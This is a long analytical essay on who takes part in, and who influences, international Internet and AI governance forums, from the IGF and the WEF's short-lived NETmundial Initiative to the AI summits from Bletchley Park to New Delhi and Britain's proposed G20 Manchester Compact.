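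Working groups organised by ICANN and the technical bodies drafted the plan in detail, and the US government had the final say on whether it was good enough. ICANN's leaders were also promoting other venues in 2014, including the NETmundial Initiative with the World Economic Forum, so the IGF was one of several places where the parties got used to the idea. The episode still fits Hofmann, Katzenbach and Gollatz's description of governance very well, because a technical routine that most users had never heard of became a political problem, and the people who depended on it had to work out a new arrangement.

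Other claims are less convincing. Caeiro and colleagues suggest a link between the forum's debates and India's 2016 ban on Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free access to selected websites, but the workshop they cite took place in 2018. They also credit the forum with a role in shaping the Christchurch Call, the agreement between governments and companies to fight terrorist content online. An interviewee from a technology company dated the important conversations to the Berlin meeting in November 2019, six months after the call's launch. Those conversations might have affected how signatories put the call into practice, but they came too late to shape its origin.

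The Berlin meeting did help a Brazilian civil society expert gain access to legislators at home. The organisers revived a special track for members of parliament that year, and several Brazilian legislators attended. One of them introduced a bill against online disinformation the next year. The expert told Caeiro et al. that legislators met in Berlin invited the expert and colleagues to the first drafting meetings. The bill passed the Senate in 2020 and then stalled in the lower house. This is about as clear a case as there is of the IGF giving someone standing outside the meeting itself, though only with a few politicians who wanted advice on a subject they found difficult.

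AI was a popular subject at the IGF in 2018 and again in 2023, when 27 sessions dealt with it and some people at the Kyoto meeting started calling the forum the "AI-GF". Caeiro and colleagues present this as evidence that the agenda keeps up with events, a much more modest claim than the one they make about exchange points. The forum may be able to do less about AI than about exchange points. African network operators saved money by connecting to each other, and they had lacked information, contacts and a little trust. An AI developer facing a compulsory audit or a licensing rule already has plenty of information and may well stand to lose from the rule, so a forum that can only inform people and introduce them to each other has much less to offer.

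## The World Economic Forum and the NETmundial Initiative

Unlike the IGF, which is open to anyone who registers, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos is by invitation only. The Forum is a non-profit foundation based outside Geneva. No government created it, and no treaty or election gives it a role in public affairs. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, told Garsten and Sörbom for *Discreet Power* (2018) that "we were not mandated by anybody". Presidents and prime ministers still come to its meetings. In 2014 the Forum tried to use that standing in Internet governance, but the attempt collapsed in under two years.

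### Money, invitations and the programme

Christina Garsten and Adrienne Sörbom, ethnographers at Stockholm University, followed the Forum on and off for four years and went to Davos in 2011, 2012 and 2013. Forum staff often refused them entry, so they did much of their research in lobbies, hotel bars and cafés, talking to participants, employees, drivers and protesters. They changed everyone's name except Schwab's.

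The World Economic Forum began as a business organisation. Schwab, a professor of business policy, founded it in 1971 as the European Management Forum, to help European companies catch up with American management methods. It first invited political leaders in 1974. In 1976 it began signing up what it regarded as the world's thousand leading companies as members, and it took its present name in 1987. When Garsten and Sörbom wrote, about a thousand large companies funded its work, and some members of its governing board came from those companies. Schwab had argued from the start that managers should serve employees, customers and the wider community as well as shareholders. This "stakeholder" theory allowed the Forum to present a club of companies as a meeting place for the whole of society.

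Businesspeople are also the largest group at Forum meetings. Garsten and Sörbom sampled participants at meetings in Davos and elsewhere between 2011 and 2013, and classed 41% as business, 16% as senior public officials, 16% as NGO representatives and 13% as academics. The average age was 56.

A department in Geneva screens possible guests, which can take a year. Its staff look at a person's education, career and integrity, check references, and consider whether the Forum needs that person. The manager in charge described the work as "basically a marketing function", which seems fair, because the Forum's credibility depends on who attends. Famous guests make an invitation valuable to less famous ones. The Forum also reconsiders invitations for every event, so people who want to be invited again have a reason to help it between events.

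Garsten and Sörbom experienced the benefits on a small scale in 2011, when they had lunch at a café in Davos with the head of an association of some two hundred companies. Several well-known people came over to greet him. For the next few days the waiters, who didn't know who the two women were, kept the table for them without a reservation because of the people they had been seen with.

The Forum settles much of the agenda before anyone reaches Davos. Each November in those years, it gathered about 1,500 invited experts in Dubai to prepare for the January meeting in small Global Agenda Councils, one for each topic. The councils, since renamed Global Future Councils, write reports and promote the ideas in them all year, so they are probably a better place to look for influence on policy than the Davos speeches.

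One member, an academic whom Garsten and Sörbom call Mathew Tong, had attended for five years and said he never knew what, if anything, the councils were achieving. He had skipped the opening session to go swimming. He hoped he would eventually get to Davos if he kept coming, and he thought most of the others had the same hope.

Garsten and Sörbom call the result "discretionary governance", meaning influence that the Forum and its members exercise as they see fit, outside democratic controls. They think the Forum's authority is fragile because it lasts only as long as others recognise it. They have good evidence on how the Forum picks its guests and how the guests feel about it. They have much less on whether governments act differently afterwards, because guards turned them away from the rooms where they might have found out, though Tong's account suggests they may have missed little.

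Defenders of the Forum can point to its role in diplomacy. The Forum says that Greece and Turkey stepped back from war by signing a declaration at Davos in 1988, and that Nelson Mandela and South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, made their first joint appearance abroad at Davos in 1992. Mandela and de Klerk had already been negotiating at home, so the Forum deserves only part of the credit. Still, a private host can bring political enemies and heads of companies together without anyone having to vote or defend an official position, and it is hard to see the IGF doing this.

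### A meeting in São Paulo

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of the agency's Internet surveillance. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, denounced the surveillance at the UN. The heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations worried that governments would blame every Western-based Internet body, and published a statement criticising the surveillance and calling for ICANN to become less American. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, then made an unplanned trip to Brasília, and Rousseff announced that Brazil would host an international meeting.

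The organisers had to decide who could speak for the world's Internet users. A few months before the meeting, Mueller and Wagner called this the "bootstrapping problem" in *Finding a Formula for Brazil*. A new institution needs a committee to write its rules, but somebody has to choose the committee, and somebody has to choose the people who choose it. A small group can agree quickly, but the people it leaves out have little reason to accept the result, while a large group may never agree.

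The early signs were poor. The International Chamber of Commerce's Internet arm gave all five business places on one preparatory committee to Americans. ICANN and the technical organisations also looked likely to hold key positions at a meeting that was largely about their own future.

Even so, the meeting, called NETmundial, went well. About 1,500 people from governments, companies, international organisations and civil society met in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014 and produced a non-binding statement of principles and a roadmap for future work. According to Julia Pohle, then a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, many people praised the meeting as open, inclusive and transparent. It probably helped that it ended after two days, so nobody had to decide who would run it afterwards.

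### Permanent seats

Chehadé already had a connection with the Forum, which had co-convened a panel of prominent people on Internet cooperation that ICANN set up in 2013. On 28 August 2014 the Forum launched the NETmundial Initiative in Geneva, with ICANN as a partner, to continue the work of the São Paulo meeting. An early Forum brief called it the "World Economic Forum NETmundial Initiative".

In its launch announcement, *New Initiative on Internet Governance (LIVE EVENT)* (2014), the World Economic Forum offered the use of its "leader-level" communities, meaning ministries, industries and experts outside the technology sector who did not normally attend Internet meetings. The offer was sensible because problems such as privacy and trade rules need ministers, and Mueller and Wagner thought that ministers had been choosing other conferences over the IGF. The Forum planned to hold a summit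 on the subject at Davos the following January.

The initiative formally launched on 6 November 2014, with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) as the third organiser. The organisers offered a website where people with an Internet problem could look for partners, money and solutions. They also announced a Coordination Council, which they would form "through a bottom-up process" (PR Newswire, *NETmundial Initiative Goes Live, Global Internet Community Invited to Participate*, 2014). When it emerged that five of the council's 25 seats would be permanent, critics began calling it the Internet's Security Council. The three organisers had taken one permanent seat each and set aside the other two for the IGF and the technical organisations.

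On 16 November the Internet Society, the parent body of the engineers who write the Internet's technical standards, refused to take part in the initiative. The Internet Society (2014) argued that everyone should be concentrating on the end of US oversight of ICANN, that no single global platform could coordinate every Internet issue, and that the organisers were not forming this one in an open, accountable or bottom-up way.

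The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of senior engineers that oversees the technical design of the Internet, refused on 4 December, but its criticism was milder. It thought the website might be valuable and objected only to the council, because a formal body in charge of the project could discourage other people from taking part. It concluded that "No coordination council is needed now" (IAB, 2014).

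The organisers were short of volunteers. On 25 November, *New 'Internet Security Council' struggling to get off the ground* (2014), an article on the technology news site *The Register*, reported ten nominations for the council. By 1 December there were 17, and the platform had attracted three proposals. That day the organisers gave up the permanent seats after a long argument at an IGF meeting in Geneva, according to *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014).

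The concession was limited. Each organiser still had a seat for the council's first term of 18 months, according to a letter that the secretariat of the NETmundial Initiative (2015) sent to ICANN's governmental committee in January. The secretariat had left two more seats open for the IGF and the technical organisations, but neither took one. By then the organisers had spent two months arguing about seats on a council that could do very little, and had promised that it would have no power to intervene in anyone's project.

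The organizers filled the other twenty council seats after they extended the deadline to 15 December and nominations rose to 46. The members included Penny Pritzker, the US commerce secretary; Lu Wei, China's Internet minister; and people from Human Rights Watch and the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of campaigning groups. The Forum's usual method of attracting important people had worked, at least for the council.

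### Whether business belonged there

Writing for the Internet Governance Project soon after the August launch, Milton Mueller objected that Chehadé and his allies at the Forum had picked the insiders themselves and had given the Initiative the name of a respected meeting it had little in common with. He also suspected that the "leaders" wanted a way to leave the IGF and work without the ordinary participants, since they could have brought the ministers and executives to the IGF instead.

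Mueller was more divided on the charge of elite domination. He thought the fear was legitimate, but argued that a system cannot be called multistakeholder if it leaves out business, especially the companies that run networks and Internet services. In his view, if critics treat any company's presence as proof of corruption, no multistakeholder body can satisfy them. A defender of the Just Net Coalition, the group Mueller had in mind, replied that the coalition accepted an important role for business in competitive markets but opposed giving companies an equal say with democratic governments in decisions.

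Mueller seems right that the presence of companies did not discredit the Initiative. Many engineers in the IETF, the standards body that both groups in Jongen and Scholte's survey trusted most, work for companies. But the mix of companies was odd, because Google and the other big online services were missing from the early preparations. The Forum had brought in executives as leaders of society in general, and the people who ran the Internet had no particular reason to defer to them.

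Mueller also thought the critics were wasting their energy. In his view, neither the Forum nor its rivals were creating any new authority over the Internet, and much of the quarrel was about "who gets face time on the global stage".

### The end in 2016

The organisers committed little money to the Initiative. When the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, asked ICANN what it had spent, ICANN referred it to an agreement under which ICANN, the Forum and CGI.br each paid $201,667, or about $605,000 in all. By comparison, ICANN had spent $1.5 million on the São Paulo meeting. The agreement did not require the three organisers to support the Initiative after 30 June 2016.

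In February 2016 the council met in Madrid to discuss the Initiative's future. Its agenda, reproduced by the domain name industry blog Domain Mondo (2016), included the "withdrawal" of the Forum and ICANN and the financial and political consequences. Lawrence Strickling, the US official in charge of the ICANN transition, told the meeting that after two years few people in the community saw a need for the Initiative, and asked why it should continue if nobody wanted it. The communiqué, republished by ITRealms (2016), was more positive, suggesting that CGI.br might provide a home and proposing some work on national Internet governance and perhaps a conference in 2019. But the council shut down that summer, and in August its remaining staff advertised for a new group to take over its online map of Internet problems and solutions.

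A sympathetic account of the Madrid meeting, published on the Internet industry site CircleID (2016), described the Initiative as a fall-back in case governments rejected the multistakeholder model. By that account, it was no longer urgent once the UN had renewed the IGF's mandate in December 2015. This may explain why nobody fought to keep the Initiative, but not why the Internet Society and the IAB refused to join more than a year before the renewal, when governments could still have rejected the model.

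The Forum's standing with ministers and executives was never in doubt, and they were willing to sit on the council. But the refusal mattered because the organisers said they were acting for the "global Internet community", so the engineers and campaigners who thought of themselves as that community had to agree. These people already had places to meet and lost nothing by staying away. They also judged institutions by whether anyone could join and whether participants made the rules. The Forum's careful selection of participants, which makes a Davos badge worth having, therefore counted against it.

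The IAB would probably have tolerated the NETmundial Initiative as a website with no council. The Internet Society would have been harder to persuade because it doubted that the world needed a central platform at all, and it still did not join after the organisers dropped the permanent seats. The original São Paulo meeting kept its reputation. Brazil hosted a tenth-anniversary meeting in April 2024, which the Internet Governance Project (2024) found disappointing and badly organised, although it still called the original a transformative moment.

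### The Forum and AI

The Forum did not borrow anyone else's name for its work on AI. In June 2023 it launched the AI Governance Alliance, which it now calls the AI Global Alliance. The School of Social Sciences and Technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) lists three strands of the alliance's work: safe systems, responsible applications, and governance and regulation. It names IBM and Accenture, which both sell AI services, as "knowledge partners".

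The membership has grown quickly. One World Economic Forum page gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page gives more than 1,200 individuals and 600 organisations. Those named on the Forum's *Our Partners* page include senior executives of OpenAI, Meta, Google Cloud and IBM, ministers from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

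AI governance suits the Forum much better than Internet governance did. The companies that build the most widely used AI systems are taking part, and their executives and the ministers involved are the sort of people who already go to Davos. AI also has no equivalent of the Internet Society, with decades of its own procedures and enough standing to embarrass a newcomer by refusing a seat. The drawback is that these companies are helping to write advice for the regulators who would have to oversee them.

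The alliance published a series of briefing papers in January 2024 and a report for policymakers, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, that October. Its more recent work leans towards helping companies use AI. The alliance's stated purpose now begins with the "adoption" of AI and mentions governance after industry and national competitiveness. For Davos in January 2026 the Forum published *Proof Over Promise*, a study of organisations using AI. The World Economic Forum's *AM26 List of Forum Publications* (2026) includes it among the launches.

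There is little evidence that any regulator has put the alliance's recommendations into a rule, or that any developer has changed a safety test because of them. The closest thing to official take-up is a statement by Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, reported in the Indian newspaper DT Next. He called the collaboration "instrumental in making AI benefits universally accessible" but did not name a policy that came out of it. Officials do borrow from reports without saying so, and ruling this out would require comparing the 2024 report with later laws and guidance. There is also no sign that the alliance has displaced regulation, such as a government citing it as a reason to drop a bill.

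Members get a credential they can show to others. TUM announced that one of its professors had joined. In July 2026 the software company Altimetrik joined the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, which runs the alliance, and *Altimetrik joins World Economic Forum AI excellence centre* (Salivio, 2026) reported this as news. Altimetrik sells an AI system to large businesses, so the Forum's name is presumably useful to its sales staff.

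The January 2026 meeting in Davos was one of the largest so far. It drew more than 60 heads of state, a record 400 or more political leaders, and 830 chief executives and chairs, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Davos dialogue delivers* (2026). Madhyamam's *Davos 2026 sees leaders urge caution on AI governance* (2026) reports that AI dominated the discussions and that the mood was cautious because governments and companies were adopting the technology quickly without clear global rules. By then, governments that wanted AI companies to make specific promises about safety had created their own summits, also by invitation.

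## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three, and Geneva will host the fifth in June 2027. The series has no charter or permanent secretariat. Each host government chooses the subject, draws up the guest list and leads negotiations on a final text.

### The guest list at Bletchley Park

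British officials focused the Bletchley summit on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones then in use. They concentrated on two dangers, that someone might use such a model to help with a biological or cyber attack and that people might lose control of the systems. The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged the risks of discrimination, misinformation and mass automation, but argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them.

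The organisers of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park limited it to about 100 participants. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wrote that this meant "very tough decisions about invitations". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford said the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models", so that governments could scrutinise them properly.

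The guest list was looser than Clifford's rule. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists 27 governments besides Britain's, seven international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 universities, research institutes, foundations and campaign groups as confirmed attendees. The 40 include Helsing, a German defence company, and techUK, a British trade association. Neither was building frontier models, so the rule that explains why OpenAI and Anthropic were there does not explain why these two were.

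Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union bodies and human rights groups, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their complaint that the summit was a "closed door event" dominated by Big Tech and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The guest list partly supports this complaint, as it included no trade unions, but academics and non-profit bodies outnumbered companies.

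The critics have better evidence from the second day, when a smaller group met to discuss testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement from that session, lists as participants the leaders of the European Union and ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and ten companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). China does not appear, although its government, Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list. Neither do India, Brazil, the African governments or any of the 46 academic and civil society bodies.

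This session came closest to substantive oversight. The participants agreed that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models before and after release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do such testing. The organisers had a reasonable case for limiting attendance, since a government cannot test a model without the developer's cooperation and officials will not discuss weapons risks in front of everybody. But campaigners who attended Bletchley were left out of the conversation most likely to affect what developers did.

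In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was that both the United States and China joined the declaration. New Zealand, which had been invited to the summit, joined only in October 2024.

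The British government told Parliament that the event had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". Governments usually praise their own summits, but this one seems to have given Britain some lasting standing, and another prime minister was relying on it three years later.

### Seoul's two tiers

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The leaders who signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) represented the same ten countries and the European Union that had met on Bletchley's second day, and the statement refers back to that meeting. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) explains that the leaders agreed the Statement of Intent and the Seoul Declaration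 on the first day, and that ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement on the second day.

Mexico and New Zealand are on the UK government's list of countries behind the ministers' statement, though they were not on Bletchley's. Brazil, Ireland and China were on Bletchley's list but are missing from this one. Ireland's absence hardly matters, since the European Union signed, but China's does. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

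The Seoul ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories had, promising to develop shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without precautions. China may have objected to that promise, to being outside the leaders' group for a second time, or to something else. AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, which attracted more attention than either government text.

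### Paris changes the subject

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and called it the AI Action Summit. Its five workstreams covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance. Safety was one topic in the trust workstream. More than 1,000 people took part.

The change suited France, the host. In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis pointed out that France had about 590 AI start-ups, which raised around €3 billion in 2022, and a national favourite in Mistral AI. He compared AI summits to the Olympic Games, which countries want out of pride even though they rarely pay for themselves. In Paris it helped a company to be French and growing, whereas at Bletchley companies had mattered because their models might be dangerous.

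France had promised more room for civil society, and set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. But Komaitis found that civil society organisations had great difficulty getting tickets. Governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and wrote the final communiqué alone.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. France, as host, chose the subject and the guests, but it could not get the United States or Britain to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American refusal had more to do with Donald Trump's return to office three weeks earlier. His vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against regulating AI too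 heavily.

### Six hundred thousand people in New Delhi

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told the newsletter Transformer that the summit's three goals were to get countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, to present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for poorer countries. Seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, covered these goals and many other subjects.

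Asked about the move away from safety for Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), Singh replied that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". The organisers still kept a working group on safe and trusted AI, which was to produce a shared collection of evaluation tools and a governance framework. Brazil, which had been outside the inner circle at Bletchley and was not among the signatories in Seoul, chaired this group with Japan. Being chosen by India as a co-chair did more for Brazil's position than attending Bletchley had.

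India's summit recorded 600,000 participants. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) notes that it was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. The figure is not directly comparable with Bletchley's 100 because the organisers opened the event to the general public and held a large AI exhibition alongside it.

Civil society groups could not attend the summit on the day Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, gave his speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports this exclusion, and Alanoca and Okolo cite the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. Nelson also objected to the dates, which coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The best-known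 photograph of the week shows Modi on stage holding hands with a row of technology executives, all men and mostly American.

More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including both the United States and China.

| Summit | Countries behind the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
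| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 90 | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatories more than tripled in just over two years, but they sought less control over frontier developers. The Seoul ministers wanted thresholds for severe risk, while the New Delhi signatories endorsed sovereignty, wider access to AI and stronger local AI industries, goals that few governments would oppose. Hickok and colleagues add that the declaration omits human rights and has no way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments.

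Four summits are too few to establish that a summit can have either many signatures or a demanding text but not both, and American politics explains some of the pattern. The Bletchley text was also fairly undemanding, and was notable because the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic".

### Whether the series should be narrow

In *The AI Summit Series*, written for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the Paris summit, Lucia Velasco argued that the series was losing its reason to exist. Velasco proposed inviting companies and civil society, concentrating on advanced AI, and tying the agenda closely to the work of the government AI safety institutes.

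The argument starts from the shortage of ministers' time. The G7, the G20, the OECD, UNESCO, Davos and the International Telecommunication Union all hold high-level events on AI. A head of government or chief executive cannot attend them all, and will skip those that offer nothing distinctive. At a summit with five workstreams, a leader will either touch on each or neglect some. A broad agenda would also make it harder for poorer host countries to build on the previous summit's work, and promises on unrelated subjects would pile up until nobody could keep track of them.

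Velasco also points out that most of what the first two summits achieved concerned advanced AI, which no other major forum made its main subject. This is weaker evidence for a narrow agenda than it looks. Bletchley took place a year after the release of ChatGPT, when governments were worried, the subject was new, and the American administration favoured testing. A summit with the same narrow agenda in Paris would still have faced the Trump administration.

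New Delhi's organisers could reply that they intended the summit to be broad. Most governments do not regulate a frontier developer and worry more about whether their citizens will get access to the technology at all. People who work on safety have also accepted part of this argument. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, told Transformer that the field "has not done a good job" of bringing poorer countries into the conversation.

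By 2026 Velasco and several co-authors at Oxford had proposed a compromise in which a core group of leading AI countries and companies would deal with advanced AI, while a broader track would cover the public benefits. Velasco asked the publication Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development.

That is a fair question about secret test results, but a much weaker reason to exclude countries from decisions about rules. The European Union has few frontier developers but still sets conditions for selling models to its 450 million residents. A large group of countries that are only customers could do the same if they first agreed on the conditions, which they did not do at the New Delhi summit.

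Hickok and colleagues have a different complaint, about a "participation paradox" in which summit organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but leave them out of setting the agenda and making decisions. They want permanent arrangements between summits, a published process for choosing hosts, a way to check on past promises, and sessions where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the same text. They suggest borrowing from the IGF and the original NETmundial meeting in São Paulo.

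This conflicts only partly with Velasco's position. Velasco suggested giving each category of participant equal representation on planning committees, with governments keeping the final decision. A narrow summit run that way might give a campaigner more influence than a panel at an enormous one. The two sides differ mainly over subject matter. Hickok and colleagues want human rights and the needs of poorer countries at the centre of the agenda, while Velasco would leave most of that to other forums.

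### More presence, and some influence over topics

Wider attendance probably gave outsiders some influence over which topics came up. The groups that wrote to Sunak in 2023 complained that the Bletchley summit ignored workers and present-day harms, and by 2025 the Paris summit had a workstream on the future of work. Hickok and colleagues say the gradual opening of the summits helped bring equity, sovereignty and inclusion into the discussion. But France and India had their own reasons for choosing these themes, and it is hard to say whether France would have set a different agenda if nobody had written to Sunak.

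There is much less evidence that outsiders influenced the texts or the decisions. At Bletchley, none of the 46 academic and civil society bodies was named as a participant in the session on testing. In Paris, only governments contributed to the communiqué. In New Delhi, the organisers put civil society sessions on the official programme and published the outcomes of their working groups, but excluded civil society on the day the leaders came. Hickok and colleagues remark that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted".

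Companies have been prominent at the summits from the start. Ten of them sat with the leaders at Bletchley, their commitments were the main news from Seoul, and their chief executives were on stage with Modi in New Delhi. They are outsiders in the sense that nobody elected them, but governments need their models, data and investment. Having something the host wanted seems to have mattered a good deal more than attending.

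Several groups devoted to the risk of losing control of AI, such as the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety, were on Bletchley's guest list. In New Delhi, according to Alanoca and Okolo, much of the discussion of safety and ethics had moved to side events such as AI Safety Connect. The change reflected the new host's priorities. Safety researchers were no less expert than they had been two years earlier, and the evidence of risk had, if anything, grown.

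Some caution is needed about these sources. Hickok and colleagues work for two organisations that ran a side event of over 400 people in New Delhi, and they would like a bigger part in the next summit. Alanoca and Okolo also write as advocates of wider inclusion. But the closed day and the government-only communiqué are specific claims that the organisers could easily have rebutted if they were false. The best test would be to compare what civil society groups submitted with successive drafts of a declaration. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be hard because the summits have no standard procedure for receiving submissions.

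Side events may also have effects that take longer to appear. A group of research organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America planned to launch an AI safety network in New Delhi. If one of its members later advises a regulator, as the IGF's coalition on community networks did in Brazil, the summit will deserve some credit, although the influence would have come from events outside the main programme.

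### Geneva, and everyone else's summit

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and prosperity, and the conditions for developing it responsibly. The person in charge is Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025. The government cited her experience of leading a complex international scientific organisation and her contacts. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government expects to spend nearly six million francs and has ruled that sponsors must have no influence over the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results.

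That rule is better than nothing, and stricter than any the earlier hosts are known to have announced. But its wording doesn't cover the guest list, which was the source of much of the influence at Bletchley.

The Swiss government can also give standing to meetings that others organise. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government gave a "Road to Geneva" label to the Trust Valley Days, a conference on digital trust in Lausanne. The label made a local technology conference an official step towards the summit. It may bring new voices to the summit organisers' attention, or it may just be good publicity for Lausanne.

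Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is preparing the Geneva summit, says one of its themes will be the participation of everyone in AI, including developing countries. In July 2026, at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, he announced the summit's dates and, on behalf of a coalition of about 40 countries, called for truly multistakeholder processes, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, described India as a key partner for the summit, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Alanoca and Okolo worry that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and that many people from poorer countries will need visas. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host after Geneva, in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues found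 no confirmation of this in March 2026.

Other governments and their critics have also held their own meetings. Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026) covered a June 2026 gathering in Geneva where opponents of the G7, the group of rich democracies, discussed AI and inequality. In July 2025, at China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. A year later, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) briefed participants in an expert dialogue on a season of competing meetings.

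China's conference is a limited rival to the summit series, since China has signed three of the four main summit texts. But at its own conference China chooses the guests and the agenda, and no one can exclude it from a leaders' session, as Britain and South Korea did at their summits. Governments that felt they had little say at Bletchley have some reason to go to Shanghai. If enough of them do, summit declarations will carry less weight as statements of world opinion, however many countries sign them.

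### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to try again through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain will take over the presidency from the United States at a meeting in Miami in December 2026 and host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

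In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, began by presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported his view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs what he wanted in a "Manchester Compact". He wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. He also wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI to serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

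This brings the subject back to where it was at Bletchley, and the third principle goes further than anything in the 2023 declaration. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI labs. That would be substantive oversight by any definition if governments made it compulsory, but Burnham stressed that for now it is a proposal for a conversation.

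Burnham took advice from a small circle. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and was due to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He also had a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Britain launched at Bletchley under another name, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham credited Sunak with creating the institute and called it a global asset. It gives Britain much more to offer the G20 than a venue.

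Before Paris, Velasco identified a weakness of the G20 for this purpose. Companies could make commitments at Seoul because they were participants, which Velasco thought could not have happened at a meeting of states such as the G7 or G20. In Manchester, the companies will presumably still be consulted by telephone. Asking developers what they are seeing in their own research makes sense because nobody else knows. But private calls give campaigners and poorer countries even less chance to listen in than a Bletchley session did.

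The diplomacy will also be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within Burnham's own government. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. Brown had the advantage that the crash had already happened and every participating country had a financial regulator that could carry out what the leaders agreed. Few countries have an equivalent for AI.

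Pursuing international agreement can also delay law at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. This is the closest these summits have come to displacing domestic law, because a government has given a planned international agreement priority over a bill. But Burnham's party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and it had gone a long time without producing a bill before anybody mentioned a Manchester Compact, so the G20 may just be a new excuse for the delay. The government is also spending more on testing frontier AI. If the G20 talks stall, a fair test will be whether it publishes a bill.

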